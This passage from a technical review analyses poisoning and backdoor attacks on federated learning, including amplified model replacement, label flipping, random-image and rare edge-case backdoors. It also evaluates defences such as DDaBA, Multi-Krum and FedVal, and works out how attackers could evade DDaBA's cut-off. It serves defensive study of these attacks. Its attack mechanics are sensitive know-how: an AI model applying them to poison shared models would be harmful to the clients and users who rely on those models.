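| Fed-EMNIST | 10 of 50 | 96.3% | 40.1% | 43.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 of 30 | 87.2% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
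| Fashion-MNIST | 5 of 30 | 87.2% | 36.65% | 36.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 of 50 | 87.0% | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 30 | 83.6% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 30 | 83.6% | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 50 | 82.3% | 24.5% | 34.2% |

The model was more accurate under random images than under flipped labels in all nine settings, but the gap was usually small. It was 25 percentage points on Fed-EMNIST with one attacker, about 10 on CIFAR-10 with ten attackers, and below 5 in every other setting. On Fashion-MNIST with five attackers, the gap was only 0.02 points, so the survey lists the two accuracies as equal because it cuts the figures to three decimals.

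All these figures are means, and neither publication reports how much the results varied between runs. Krum's results allow a rough estimate of this variation. With one attacker in 30, Krum should choose an honest client's update in every round, because the attacker's amplified update lies far from the others. Its accuracy should be about the same whatever the attacker does. On Fed-EMNIST, however, accuracy was 89.2% against flipped labels, 86.9% against random images and 83.1% against a third attack that sends random weights. If chance can produce differences of six points, only the two largest gaps in the table are clearly larger than that.

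The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence. In a tenth test, with 10 attackers among 30 clients on Fed-EMNIST, accuracy was again lower with flipped labels (35.6%) than with random images (43.9%). If the two attacks were equally strong and the ten settings were independent, the probability of the same attack doing more damage in all ten would be only 1 in 512. The settings share datasets and networks, so they are not fully independent, but random images probably did slightly less damage in this set-up.

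Label flipping may also have been a milder attack on two of the datasets. The original version of the paper defines it as randomly reordering a client's own labels. If the later tests used this method, a client with equal numbers of coats and trousers would keep about half its labels correct by chance, while a Fed-EMNIST writer with all ten digits would keep only about a tenth. This could help explain why the largest gap appeared on Fed-EMNIST.

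The 2020 paper contains mistakes. The tables for random images and random weights are both captioned as label flipping, although the text and the survey make clear which is which. The description of the 10-of-50 setting mentions 5 attackers but gives their share as one in five. Against a single client with random weights, Bulyan set to expect one attacker reached only 9.9% on Fashion-MNIST, which looks like a failed run because it reached 96.0% on Fed-EMNIST and 85.3% on CIFAR-10.

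### How model replacement works

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues amplify the attackers' updates so that averaging does not dilute them. This technique comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced model replacement and described it as significantly more powerful than attacks on the training data alone.

Suppose n clients take part in a round and the server counts them equally. With η for the server's learning rate, which is 1 in plain averaging, the new global model is

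w_next = w + (η / n) Σ_k (w_k − w)

The attacker trains on its bad data and obtains the weights w_a. Instead of the true update w_a − w, it sends (n / η)(w_a − w). The factor n / η cancels the server's η / n, which leaves

w_next = w_a + (η / n) Σ_honest (w_k − w)

Late in training, honest clients barely change the model, so an attacker who amplifies its update can make the global model almost identical to its own. Suppose a weight stands at 2.00. Each of 29 honest clients raises it by 0.01, and the attacker lowers it to 1.00. Plain averaging gives 1.976. If the attacker multiplies its change by 30, the number of clients, and reports −30 instead of −1, the average is 1.010.

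The attacker needs to know n and η. Clients usually don't know them, as Zhang and colleagues note, but they can try several factors and watch how the returned model changes. The original attack also trains the attacker's model both to classify the attacker's data as intended and to stay close to what a server would consider normal. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe only the multiplication.

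The assumption that honest updates are close to zero does not hold when the attack recurs in every round. Honest clients then start each round from a damaged model and make large changes to repair it. With η = 1, the formula can be rearranged as

w_next = w + (w_a − w) + ((n − 1) / n) × (average honest update)

The attacker thus has about as much influence as all the honest clients together. This may be why poisoned data usually left the models well above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Untrained random weights reduced accuracy to about 10% on all three datasets.

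Several attackers share the amplification factor, so each of five attackers among 30 clients multiplies its update by 6 instead of 30. The survey attributes the greater damage done by a single attacker to its larger factor, but the five updates have the same total weight, so five identical updates would have the same effect as one. A more likely explanation is that the attackers' models contain different errors, which partly cancel when the server averages them. On Fed-EMNIST, going from one attacker to five raised accuracy by 26 points for flipped labels but only 3 points for random images. That would fit if each attacker's shuffled labels were wrong in a different way, while the noise images led to similar errors in all the attackers' models.

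### What an amplified attack measures

Results from model replacement are hard to apply to ordinary contamination. When one client's model nearly replaces the global one, the final accuracy mostly depends on how bad a model that client produces from its own data. With ordinary averaging, it depends on how far a small share of bad updates can move a model that many honest clients keep correcting. An honest client with corrupted images affects the model only through ordinary averaging, because it has no reason to multiply its update by 30.

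The comparison also lacks a control in which an honest client with clean data amplifies its update. Such a client could do considerable damage. Nguyen and colleagues list skewed labels and small client datasets among the main reasons honest updates disagree, and the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 clients held only some of the classes. If a client held three of ten classes and its model misclassified every image from the other seven, accuracy on a balanced test set could not exceed 30%.

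Krum partly substitutes for this control, because it makes a single client's model the new global model in each round. In the tests with one attacker, Krum's accuracy was 7 to 16 points below that of unattacked averaging. The amplified attacks under plain averaging lowered accuracy by 56 to 81 points, so most of that damage seems to come from the bad data. But Krum chooses a client whose update is typical, and may choose a different one in each round, so its loss is probably smaller than the loss from using an arbitrary honest client's model. The loss also depends on how the data are divided among clients. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients and no attackers, accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and 46.9% with Krum.

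In the survey's backdoor tests, the attackers relabelled only some of their genuine images as class 0. Under plain averaging, accuracy on the task was 86.6% on the digits, 80.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 61.2% on CIFAR-10. The survey does not state whether these attackers amplified their updates, but they probably did, since the model labelled 82% to 94% of the chosen images as 0. If so, these results suggest that a client that amplifies its updates but has mostly clean data does far less damage than the attackers in the main comparison.

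### Damage to genuine images

Random images lowered accuracy by 40 to 69 points on a test set made up entirely of genuine images. The survey suggests that flipped labels do more damage because they are errors on the task's own images, while OOD samples should in theory add error only outside the task's distribution. If OOD samples were limited in this way, the random images would not have lowered accuracy on genuine ones. The explanation may still account for part of the gap between the two attacks.

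The earlier two-weight example helps show how amplification changes the result. Nine clients hold a genuine input, and the tenth holds a bad sample. A negative average gradient on w₁ improves the model on the genuine input. The figures below are again hand calculations.

| Sample at the tenth client | Average gradient on w₁, ordinary update | Average gradient on w₁, update multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
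| Flipped label | −0.019 | 0.77 |
| Foreign, overlapping | −0.061 | 0.35 |
| Foreign, no overlap | −0.107 | −0.107 |

When attackers amplify their updates, both the flipped label and the overlapping foreign sample push w₁ in the wrong direction, and only the sample with no overlap remains harmless. Random images count as overlapping samples because pixel noise overlaps with almost any genuine image.

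Over many steps, the example predicts a much bigger difference between the attacks than the experiments found. With an amplified flipped label, training stops when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, so the model misclassifies the genuine input. With the overlapping foreign sample, training can keep lowering w₂ until the model classifies both inputs correctly, so the damage should be temporary.

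In the experiments, random images had a lasting effect. One likely reason is that a client whose data is mostly noise has too little genuine data to correct its model during a round, however much spare capacity the network has, and amplification spreads the resulting damage to every client. How far this explanation applies depends on the share of noise in the attackers' data, which the researchers do not report.

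A better test of the explanation would be to repeat the attacks without amplification, giving each attacker the same number of flipped, foreign and random samples. The test would also record how the model labels new noise images, since accuracy on clean digits does not measure this.

### The order under robust rules

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also ran both attacks against the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, with two settings each for the last two. By a hand count of the 63 comparisons (seven defences by nine attack settings), accuracy was lower with random images than with flipped labels in 34 and higher in 29, so flipping no longer has the small advantage it had under plain averaging.

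Wherever the two attacks differed most, random images did more damage than flipped labels, the reverse of the order under plain averaging. Two of these differences occurred on CIFAR-10 with 10 attackers among 50 clients, and the table gives the accuracy for that setting.

| Rule | Flipped labels | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.2% | 74.0% |
| Median | 82.9% | 80.7% |
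| Krum | 77.0% | 74.1% |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 20 updates | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Bulyan, f = 1 | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Bulyan, f = 5 | 85.4% | 84.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, again with ten attackers, Bulyan with f = 1 kept 78.8% accuracy against flipped labels and 69.3% against random images. In these tests Bulyan removes 2f clients before it averages, so with f = 1 it removes two and leaves at least eight attackers in the average. With f = 5 it can remove all ten.

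It is unclear why random images did more damage when a rule removed too few attackers. They might give the attackers similar updates that reinforce one another, but then they should also do more damage under plain averaging, where flipped labels did more. The effect was absent on Fed-EMNIST, where Bulyan with f = 1 ended at 58.1% under both attacks. Without a measure of spread, even differences of nine points could be due to chance.

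The choice of defence affected accuracy far more than the choice of attack. Multi-Krum averaging 20 updates kept accuracy within about 1.5 percentage points of the unattacked level, or above it, for both attacks on all three datasets. These results used a setting suited to the number of attackers, which a real server would not know. To avoid this problem, the same researchers proposed a rule that drops clients based on their accuracy on a validation set.

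Plain noise is also the crudest kind of synthetic data. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found in *Fabricated Flips* that attackers with no real data could do serious damage, even under robust aggregation rules, by optimising artificial images against the current global model.

### Flipping one class without amplification

Randomly reordering labels damages every class the attacker holds. An attacker can instead change only one class, for example by labelling all its dog images as cats. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this without amplification. They divided the data at random among 50 clients, and the server picked five clients in each of 200 rounds. The main measure was recall, the share of a class's test images that the model labels correctly.

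With five malicious clients, or 10% of the total, the average changes over ten runs were as follows, in percentage points.

| Label change | Recall of the true class | Recall of the assigned class | Change across the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: airplane to bird | −6.3 | +1.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10: car to truck | −6.2 | +2.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10: dog to cat | −6.1 | +3.0 | 0.2 |
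| Fashion-MNIST: trousers to dress | −2.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: coat to shirt | −10.0 | +2.4 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST: shirt to T-shirt | −8.9 | +2.6 | 0.2 |

These differences are more reliable than those between random images and shuffled labels, since the largest standard deviation for the true class was only 1.45 points. But they would barely affect overall accuracy. Losing six points of recall in one of ten equally large classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points, and the higher recall of the assigned class offsets part of that loss.

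A model can stop recognising a class entirely while its overall accuracy drops only slightly. When 40% of clients labelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear from their results whether random images damaged all classes equally or pushed most predictions towards a single class.

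Tolpegin and colleagues found that relabelling airplanes as birds usually caused a larger loss than relabelling dogs as cats, across the range of attacker shares they tried. They had expected the attack to work best on classes that the model already confuses, and an unattacked model labelled 200 dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds. How similar two classes look was therefore a poor guide to how much damage a wrong label would do.

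The damage also depended on when the attackers took part. If they poisoned only the first 75 rounds, the model recovered quickly and normally ended as accurate as one that had never been attacked. If they were active late in training, the result depended on whether an attacker took part in the last round. In the dog-to-cat attack, final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% when one did and 73.1% when none did. For coats labelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

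By a hand calculation, a server that picks five clients out of 50 will pick none of the five malicious ones in 58% of rounds. The model therefore had frequent chances to recover, which the models in the amplified comparison never had. Attackers could reduce these chances by being available more often than honest clients, for instance by keeping their phones plugged in day and night. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, this extra availability raised the loss in recall above 20 points.

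Tolpegin and colleagues also propose a defence that needs no trusted data. From each update, the server extracts only the weights feeding the attacked class's output, then plots them as a single point using principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many numbers in a few. The malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster even when only 2% of clients were malicious. If the attacked class is unknown, the server repeats the procedure for every class.

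The defence may be less useful against random images because they have no true class whose output the attacker consistently lowers. If all the noise images carry one label, the weights for that label might still stand out. The tests used data split randomly among clients, so they do not show whether the clusters stay separate when honest clients hold different classes.

### Unamplified poisoning at realistic client numbers

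Other studies also found that poisoned data have a limited effect when attackers do not amplify their updates. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues found that ordinary mislabelled data were not an effective attack, even when the mislabelled examples were about as numerous as a client's own training data. Tolpegin and colleagues measured an effect, but when 10% of clients were malicious, it was mostly a loss of six to ten points in one class.

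Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible for an attacker to poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, far below the 3% to 33% in the comparison of random images and flipped labels. They based this limit on surveys of federated learning and discussions among experts, and note that controlling a large share of devices would be costly. Earlier tests typically assumed that 25% of clients were malicious, which would mean controlling 250 million phones for a phone keyboard with a billion users.

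Amplification makes the attack even harder to carry out. An attacker can poison a phone's data just by putting pictures on it, but must control the software that computes the update to multiply it. For this reason, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible for only 0.01% of clients to manipulate their updates.

With 0.1% of clients malicious, the strongest data poisoning lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% according to the paper's introduction, but by about 5 points from 82.3% according to its results section. Even the larger drop is small compared with the losses from amplified attacks. Malicious clients also rarely took part in the FEMNIST tests. The server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so by a hand calculation only about 5% of rounds included any of the 34 malicious ones.

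This study tested flipped labels on genuine or slightly noisy inputs but no images of pure noise, which limits what it shows about random images. Its measure of damage is also limited, because it compares only the highest accuracy each model reached in any round, with and without the attack. A model that reached 86% and then collapsed would count as undamaged, and the results of Tolpegin and colleagues suggest that the last rounds matter most.

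The server can also limit the length of updates, a method called norm bounding, which removes most or all of the extra length from an update multiplied by 30. In the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm bounding did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With up to 1% of clients malicious, attacks of either kind lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested norm bounding against backdoors but did not include it in their comparison of random images and flipped labels.

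The reassuring results apply mainly to services with thousands of clients or more. In a federation of ten hospitals, one with a faulty scanner makes up a tenth of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 organisations that each collect data from many people. They found that data poisoning had no effect under plain averaging, even when they concentrated the poisoned data in a few organisations. But these tests also used flipped labels, and one bad organisation makes up a fifth as large a share of 50 as it does of ten.

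## Rejecting clients by their accuracy on a validation set

A server that holds some labelled task images can test each client's model on them instead of comparing the distances between updates. *Game of Gradients* does this with Shapley values. In an earlier and simpler method, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the server builds the global model with and without each client and removes the clients that raise the validation loss most. The server must still decide how many to remove. In a test with 20 attackers among 100 clients and 100 validation images, this method cut the trimmed mean's error from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. A variant that used error rates instead of losses raised the median's error from 19% to 25%, because it can remove honest clients.

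Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues designed Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Attacks (DDaBA) to work out the number of clients to discard from the validation results themselves.

### How DDaBA sets its cut-off

1. The server measures the accuracy of each client's model on the validation set.
2. It subtracts each accuracy from the best one. The result is the client's gap, which is zero for the best client.
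3. It treats the gaps as draws from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The mean gap, m, fixes the whole distribution.
4. It discards every client whose gap is at least (ln 4 + 1.5 ln 3) × m, or about 3.03m.
5. It averages the other models, giving double weight to clients with a gap of at most ln(10/9) × m, or about 0.105m.

The cut-off comes from Tukey's rule, a standard test that treats a value as an outlier if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. In an exponential distribution with mean m, the lower quartile is ln(4/3) × m and the upper quartile is ln 4 × m, so the distance between them is ln 3 × m. About 4.8% of the distribution lies above the cut-off. If honest clients' gaps followed this distribution, the server would discard an average of 1.4 out of 30 clients per round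 with no attacker present.

The DDaBA paper has two misprints that affect implementation. The first is in the top clients' combined weight, printed as 2T / (2T − R) for T top clients and R others. With one top client and 24 others, this is about −9%, so the server would subtract the best model. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives 2/26, twice the weight of each other client, as intended. The second is in the pseudocode, which repeats the top-client threshold where the outlier cut-off belongs.

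### Why ten attackers pass when five do not

Suppose 30 clients take part in a round. Honest clients have gaps of 0.02 (ignoring the best client, whose gap is zero), and attackers have gaps of 0.5.

| | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gaps | 25 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 20 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.4 |
| Mean gap | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Cut-off | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Attackers discarded | All 5 | None |

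The attackers' own gaps raise the mean and therefore the cut-off. If honest gaps are close to zero and a share q of clients has gap G, the cut-off is 3.03qG, which exceeds G when q is above 33%. This threshold doesn't depend on G, so the attackers don't change the outcome by making their models worse. In the example, nine attackers would narrowly fail to pass.

The published results for 10 amplifying attackers among 30 clients on Fed-EMNIST fit this calculation.

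| Rule | Flipped labels | Random images | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 35.6% | 43.9% | 9.9% |
| DDaBA | 42.4% | 48.2% | 10.0% |
| SDaBA | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 20 updates | 96.2% | 96.2% | 86.0% |

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but consider such a high share of attackers very unlikely. That is reasonable for the whole client population, but less so for a single round. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 30 clients at random, about 6% of rounds will contain ten or more attackers. Amplified updates can do serious damage in one such round. The experiments fixed the number of attackers per round, so they did not test this variation.

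Attackers could also sacrifice some of their clients to raise the cut-off for the others. Suppose three attackers have gaps of 0.9, three have gaps of 0.3 and the other 24 clients are honest. The mean gap is then 0.136 and the cut-off 0.41, so the server discards only the three attackers with gaps of 0.9. If those three had been honest, the cut-off would have been 0.15 and the server would have discarded the attackers with gaps of 0.3.

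The static version, SDaBA, sets the cut-off at a fixed fraction of the largest gap instead of using the outlier rule. With the fraction set to a quarter, the cut-off in the example is 0.125 for both five and ten attackers, so SDaBA discards all of them. But it always discards at least the worst client, even if every client is honest. If 30 honest clients had gaps spread evenly between 0 and 0.04, it would discard about three-quarters of them. The paper tests SDaBA only with ten attackers among 30 clients, which does not show how much this harms training in an ordinary round.

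### Comparison with Multi-Krum

DDaBA did well when at most a fifth of the clients were malicious. Against random images, it was 0.1 to 1.5 points more accurate in all nine settings than Multi-Krum set to average 20 updates. In seven of them, it was also more accurate than plain averaging without an attack. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues attribute this to the removal of honest clients with poor models, though the double weight for the best clients may also have helped.

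Multi-Krum needs a good guess at the number of attackers. In the test with ten attackers among 30 clients, it averaged 20 updates, which matched the number of honest clients. The paper also lists results for averaging 25 updates in that test. At least five of those updates must come from attackers, yet all three accuracies are identical to those for 20 updates. This looks like a copying error, so the table is poor evidence of how a wrong guess affects accuracy. The earlier results for Bulyan, which failed when it removed too few clients, are more informative.

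Unlike Multi-Krum, DDaBA does not require a guess at the number of malicious clients, but it does need a validation set. The server held 8,000 validation images for Fed-EMNIST and 2,000 for each of the other datasets, all taken from the test set. By comparison, a Fashion-MNIST client had 120 training images on average. Few real servers would have a clean validation set that large and that similar to the final test data.

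Amplification probably also made the attackers easier to find. Multiplying an update by 30 moves the submitted model far past the one the attacker trained, and the result will usually perform badly on genuine images. A client that mixes some noise images into its data and sends an unamplified update might have a gap no larger than an honest client's. The paper does not test this case.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) also compares validation with distance-based filtering. The server ranks client models by their loss on the server's own data, then adds them to the average one at a time, starting with the best, as long as the loss keeps falling. This method needs no estimate of the number of attackers. With 8 of 10 clients flipping labels on mildly skewed MNIST data, FedGreed kept 96.8% accuracy, against 32.4% for the distance-based Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum was given the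 true number of attackers, but its guarantee does not cover a malicious majority.

### Honest clients that fail the test

FedGreed's results on Fashion-MNIST, with three attackers among ten clients, show where validation can go wrong. Skew is how unevenly the classes are spread across clients.

| Attack | Skew | FedGreed | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Mild | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Flipped labels | Strong | 77.8% | 59.8% |
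| Noise added to the update | Mild | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Noise added to the update | Strong | 19.4% | 79.8% |

Kritharakis and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to the weakness of honest models under strong skew. An honest client with only one or two classes may produce a model that is barely more accurate on the full task than a corrupted one, so the server can choose the wrong model. The attackers added noise to their weights, not their images, but the server could make the same mistake under any attack that leaves a model about as inaccurate as one from an honest client with few classes.

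DDaBA has the same problem. If the best client has 90% accuracy and an honest client with data from only three of ten classes reaches 30%, the honest client's gap is 0.6, larger than the attackers' gap in the worked example. Its model may still have learned something useful. According to *FedVG* (2026), a network's last layer often absorbs most of the bias in a client's data, and validation loss overweights that layer relative to the layers below.

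Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024), three of the four researchers who designed DDaBA, retested it in *RAB2-DEF* and counted how many honest clients with skewed data the server discarded. Under label flipping, DDaBA removed nearly all five attackers in an average round, but also about one of these honest clients. In some rounds it removed all the honest clients with skewed data. The new method, RAB²-DEF, removed an average of 0.1 to 0.2 of them per round. It compares which pixels each client's model relies on when classifying the validation images, and applies DDaBA's outlier rule to the differences.

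The honest clients with skewed data ended with 76% to 84% accuracy under DDaBA and 88% to 98% under RAB²-DEF. This comparison overstates the harm of being discarded because it scores a discarded client on the model it trained alone, whereas in ordinary federated learning the server can still send that client the global model. The more lasting harm is to the global model, which may never learn a rare class if the server keeps rejecting the clients that have examples of it.

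*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to any defence that removes a set number of clients. Attackers may be over-represented in a given round, so the server has to remove more clients than it expects to be malicious, which can permanently exclude clients with unusual data. FedVal instead adjusts each client's weight using validation results, partly to help neglected classes, and it raised accuracy on under-represented labels from 32% to 53%. The paper reports substantial protection with only ten validation images per class.

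FedVal did not protect against every attack. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FedVal's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.5% and 43.4% under two attacks but 9.8% and 13.9% under two others. The paper proposes a rival method and may not have tuned FedVal well, but poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain accuracy close to random guessing.

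### Testing models the server cannot see

All these methods require the server to examine client models one by one. Secure aggregation prevents this to protect the clients' data, which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct from an individual update. In the procedure described in *Meta Federated Learning* (2021), clients set up shared secrets, upload masked updates, and then reveal just enough for the server to unmask the sum.

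Suppose client A wants to send 3 and client B wants to send 5. They agree on a secret number, 17, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 20 and −12, which add up to the correct total of 8, but it can't recover either original number. When clients mask their model updates this way, the server can still test the combined model and detect a fall in accuracy, but it can't compute the separate accuracy gaps that DDaBA needs.

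*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests clients' updates while keeping both the updates and the test data private. Each client splits its update and some of its own data into coded shares and sends them to a group of computers, none of which can read the originals. The computers jointly use data from a random group of other clients to score how much each client's model improves on the previous global model. They average each client's scores after dropping the highest and lowest, combine the best-scoring updates and reveal only the result. A separate check rejects updates whose magnitude is too large.

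When 10 of 100 clients were malicious and flipped their labels, SLVR and four simpler checks all kept about 78% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attacks tailored to each defence, SLVR kept 73.3% accuracy, while the best of the other four kept 29.1%. The attackers facing SLVR could also give one another perfect scores and honest clients the worst possible ones.

SLVR does not need a validation set on the server, but it again requires assuming a number of attackers. This number determines how many updates to keep and how many clients' data to use for each test. Using clients' data also creates a problem when many honest clients hold irrelevant images. If most of the clients chosen for a test have shoes labelled as digits, a model that has learned those labels will score well.

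### What a set of digits cannot test

Even a large, clean and representative validation set measures only how models perform on the task's own inputs. In the earlier two-weight example, training on the foreign input (0, 1) changed only w₂, and adding more validation samples like (1, 0) would not reveal that change. DDaBA would compute the same gap for the models before and after the change, and might even count the changed model among its top clients.

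DDaBA can therefore detect foreign or random images only if they lower the accuracy of a client's model on the task. Adding images of shoes to a validation set of digits would not directly fix this, because a shoe has no correct digit label. The server could check whether a client's model labels shoes with unusual confidence or consistency, but its operator would first have to guess that the foreign images are shoes.

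*RAB2-DEF* illustrates the problem by testing backdoor attacks that add a small pattern, such as a black cross, to genuine images. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Rule | Fed-EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| DDaBA | 27.4% | 31.4% | 28.9% |
| Median | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| RAB²-DEF | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

DDaBA discarded an average of 3.4 to 3.8 of the five attackers per round, perhaps because amplification had also made their models less accurate on clean images. The remaining attackers kept the backdoor partly working, while accuracy on clean images stayed within about a point of its level without an attack. The median, which uses no validation data, blocked the backdoor far better.

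RAB²-DEF's results are encouraging for patterns on genuine images, but its server also examines the models only on task images. It was not tested against the attack with random images, so the original DDaBA experiments appear to be the only ones that pair this defence with OOD samples. Those experiments did not record how the defended model labelled the noise.

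## Rare but real images used as a backdoor

A validation set can also miss real inputs if they are rare enough. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues built backdoors from such inputs, which lie in the tails of the input distribution. They mislabelled easily recognisable pictures that the task's training and test sets don't contain, such as a plane in Southwest Airlines colours. Earlier studies had found that mislabelled data did little damage unless the attacker also amplified its update, but these rare inputs were an exception.

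### Where the tail ends and foreign data begin

Let P(x) be the probability that the task's data source produces the input x. A set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if

P(x) ≤ p for every input x in the set

where p is small but greater than zero. The labels can be anything the attacker likes. Wang and colleagues exclude p = 0 because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect than inputs from its tail. Later work gives this some support. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) reports that wholly foreign images shift the running averages that many networks keep in their batch-normalisation layers. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, argue that artificial patches are easier to isolate than natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses, which worked under several robust rules.

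The inequality doesn't enforce the exclusion, since an input with probability zero also satisfies it. The practical test in the paper by Wang and colleagues has the same gap. It passes genuine images through a trained classifier and fits a mixture of bell curves, one per class, to the outputs of the second-to-last layer. The mixture gives a density for any new image. Digits from Ardis, a collection from old Swedish church records, had a far lower density than MNIST's test digits. But a conference reviewer asked whether essentially any other dataset would pass the same test, and even a picture of a shoe would probably have a low enough density to pass.

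Rare images differ more clearly from foreign ones in having a correct label. A Swedish 7 is still a 7, so labelling it 1 is a label flip on a rare input, whereas a shoe has no correct digit label. Papers differ on whether to call rare images out-of-distribution. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, describes edge-case samples as out-of-distribution, although a camera at an American airport would photograph Southwest planes every day.

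### Five tasks and their rare inputs

| Task | Clients (per round) | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from Ardis | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class drawn at random from 1,000 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
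| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 (100) | Sentences such as "Roads in Athens are" | "terrible" |

The Southwest set began as 245 photographs from Google Images. Wang and colleagues shrank them to CIFAR-10's format, set 49 aside for testing and added rotated copies, which gave 784 training images and 196 test images. Success on this test set means the model has learned something about Southwest planes in general. In the Reddit task, they tested the model on the same sentences that the attacker had trained on, so the model may simply have memorised them.

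### Poisoning with data alone

In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious client uses the same training program and settings as the other clients and changes only its data. It mixes mislabelled rare inputs with ordinary, correctly labelled ones. For the digit task, the mixture was 66 Ardis 7s and 100 EMNIST digits.

The backdoor's strength depended on the mix of rare and ordinary images. It was weak with too few rare images, which Wang and colleagues suggest as one reason earlier attacks that used only data had failed. On CIFAR-10, rare images alone also gave a weak result, though the appendix reports a case in which they worked slightly better than a mixture.

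The attack needed only 0.5–1% of all clients to be malicious. In most tests, one malicious client took part in every tenth round, which works out to one update in 100 on CIFAR-10 and one in 300 on EMNIST. These tests started from trained models with 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88% on EMNIST. Less frequent attacks took longer to work, but even one malicious update every 100 rounds gradually planted the backdoor. Wider networks were easier to backdoor than narrow ones, as one would expect if a backdoor uses spare capacity.

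Wang and colleagues show their success rates only in plots, but two later papers that repeat the attack give figures. *FLAME* (2021), which proposes a defence, reports that an undefended CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's label to 42.8% of the chosen inputs and was 84.3% accurate on the ordinary task. Dao and colleagues measured success rates of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on FEMNIST under plain averaging. They made 10% of clients malicious, which is at least ten times the share in the original paper and a hundred times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for data poisoning.

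### Why honest clients rarely correct the error

When an attacker labels ordinary 7s as 1s, honest updates correct the model in every round, because most honest clients hold 7s with the right label. This is why the models of Tolpegin and colleagues recovered so quickly once the attackers stopped. Honest updates barely correct the model on Ardis 7s, because its mistakes on them don't add to any honest client's error. They can still change the model's answer on an Ardis 7, but only through features that the Ardis 7 shares with ordinary 7s.

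Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving some honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs. In all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of these inputs, but it remained fairly strong when the attacker held only half of them.

A hand calculation for CIFAR-10 suggests why. The other half of the images went to about 2% of the honest clients, or roughly four clients with 98 images each. In ten rounds, the server makes about two picks from these four, so the model is trained on about 196 correctly labelled Southwest images. If the malicious client uses all of its Southwest images, the model is also trained on 392 mislabelled ones in those rounds.

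The earlier paper *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, 2019) allowed honest clients to hold correctly labeled samples of the targeted inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that limiting the length of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped backdoors planted by model replacement. *Attack of the Tails* is subtitled *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, but its strongest results are for a different case, in which no honest client holds the targeted inputs.

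The evidence on how long the backdoor lasts is mixed. Dao and colleagues ran 300 more rounds after the attack ended and counted how many passed before the success rate fell below 50%. On FEMNIST, the rare-image backdoor lasted 198 rounds, compared with 48 for a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the rare-image backdoor lasted 0 rounds and the patch backdoor lasted 263. They conclude that rare-image backdoors generally persist longer, but only the FEMNIST figures support this. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because the rare-image backdoor's success rate never rose above 50.5%, so it could drop below the threshold at once without the backdoor fading much.

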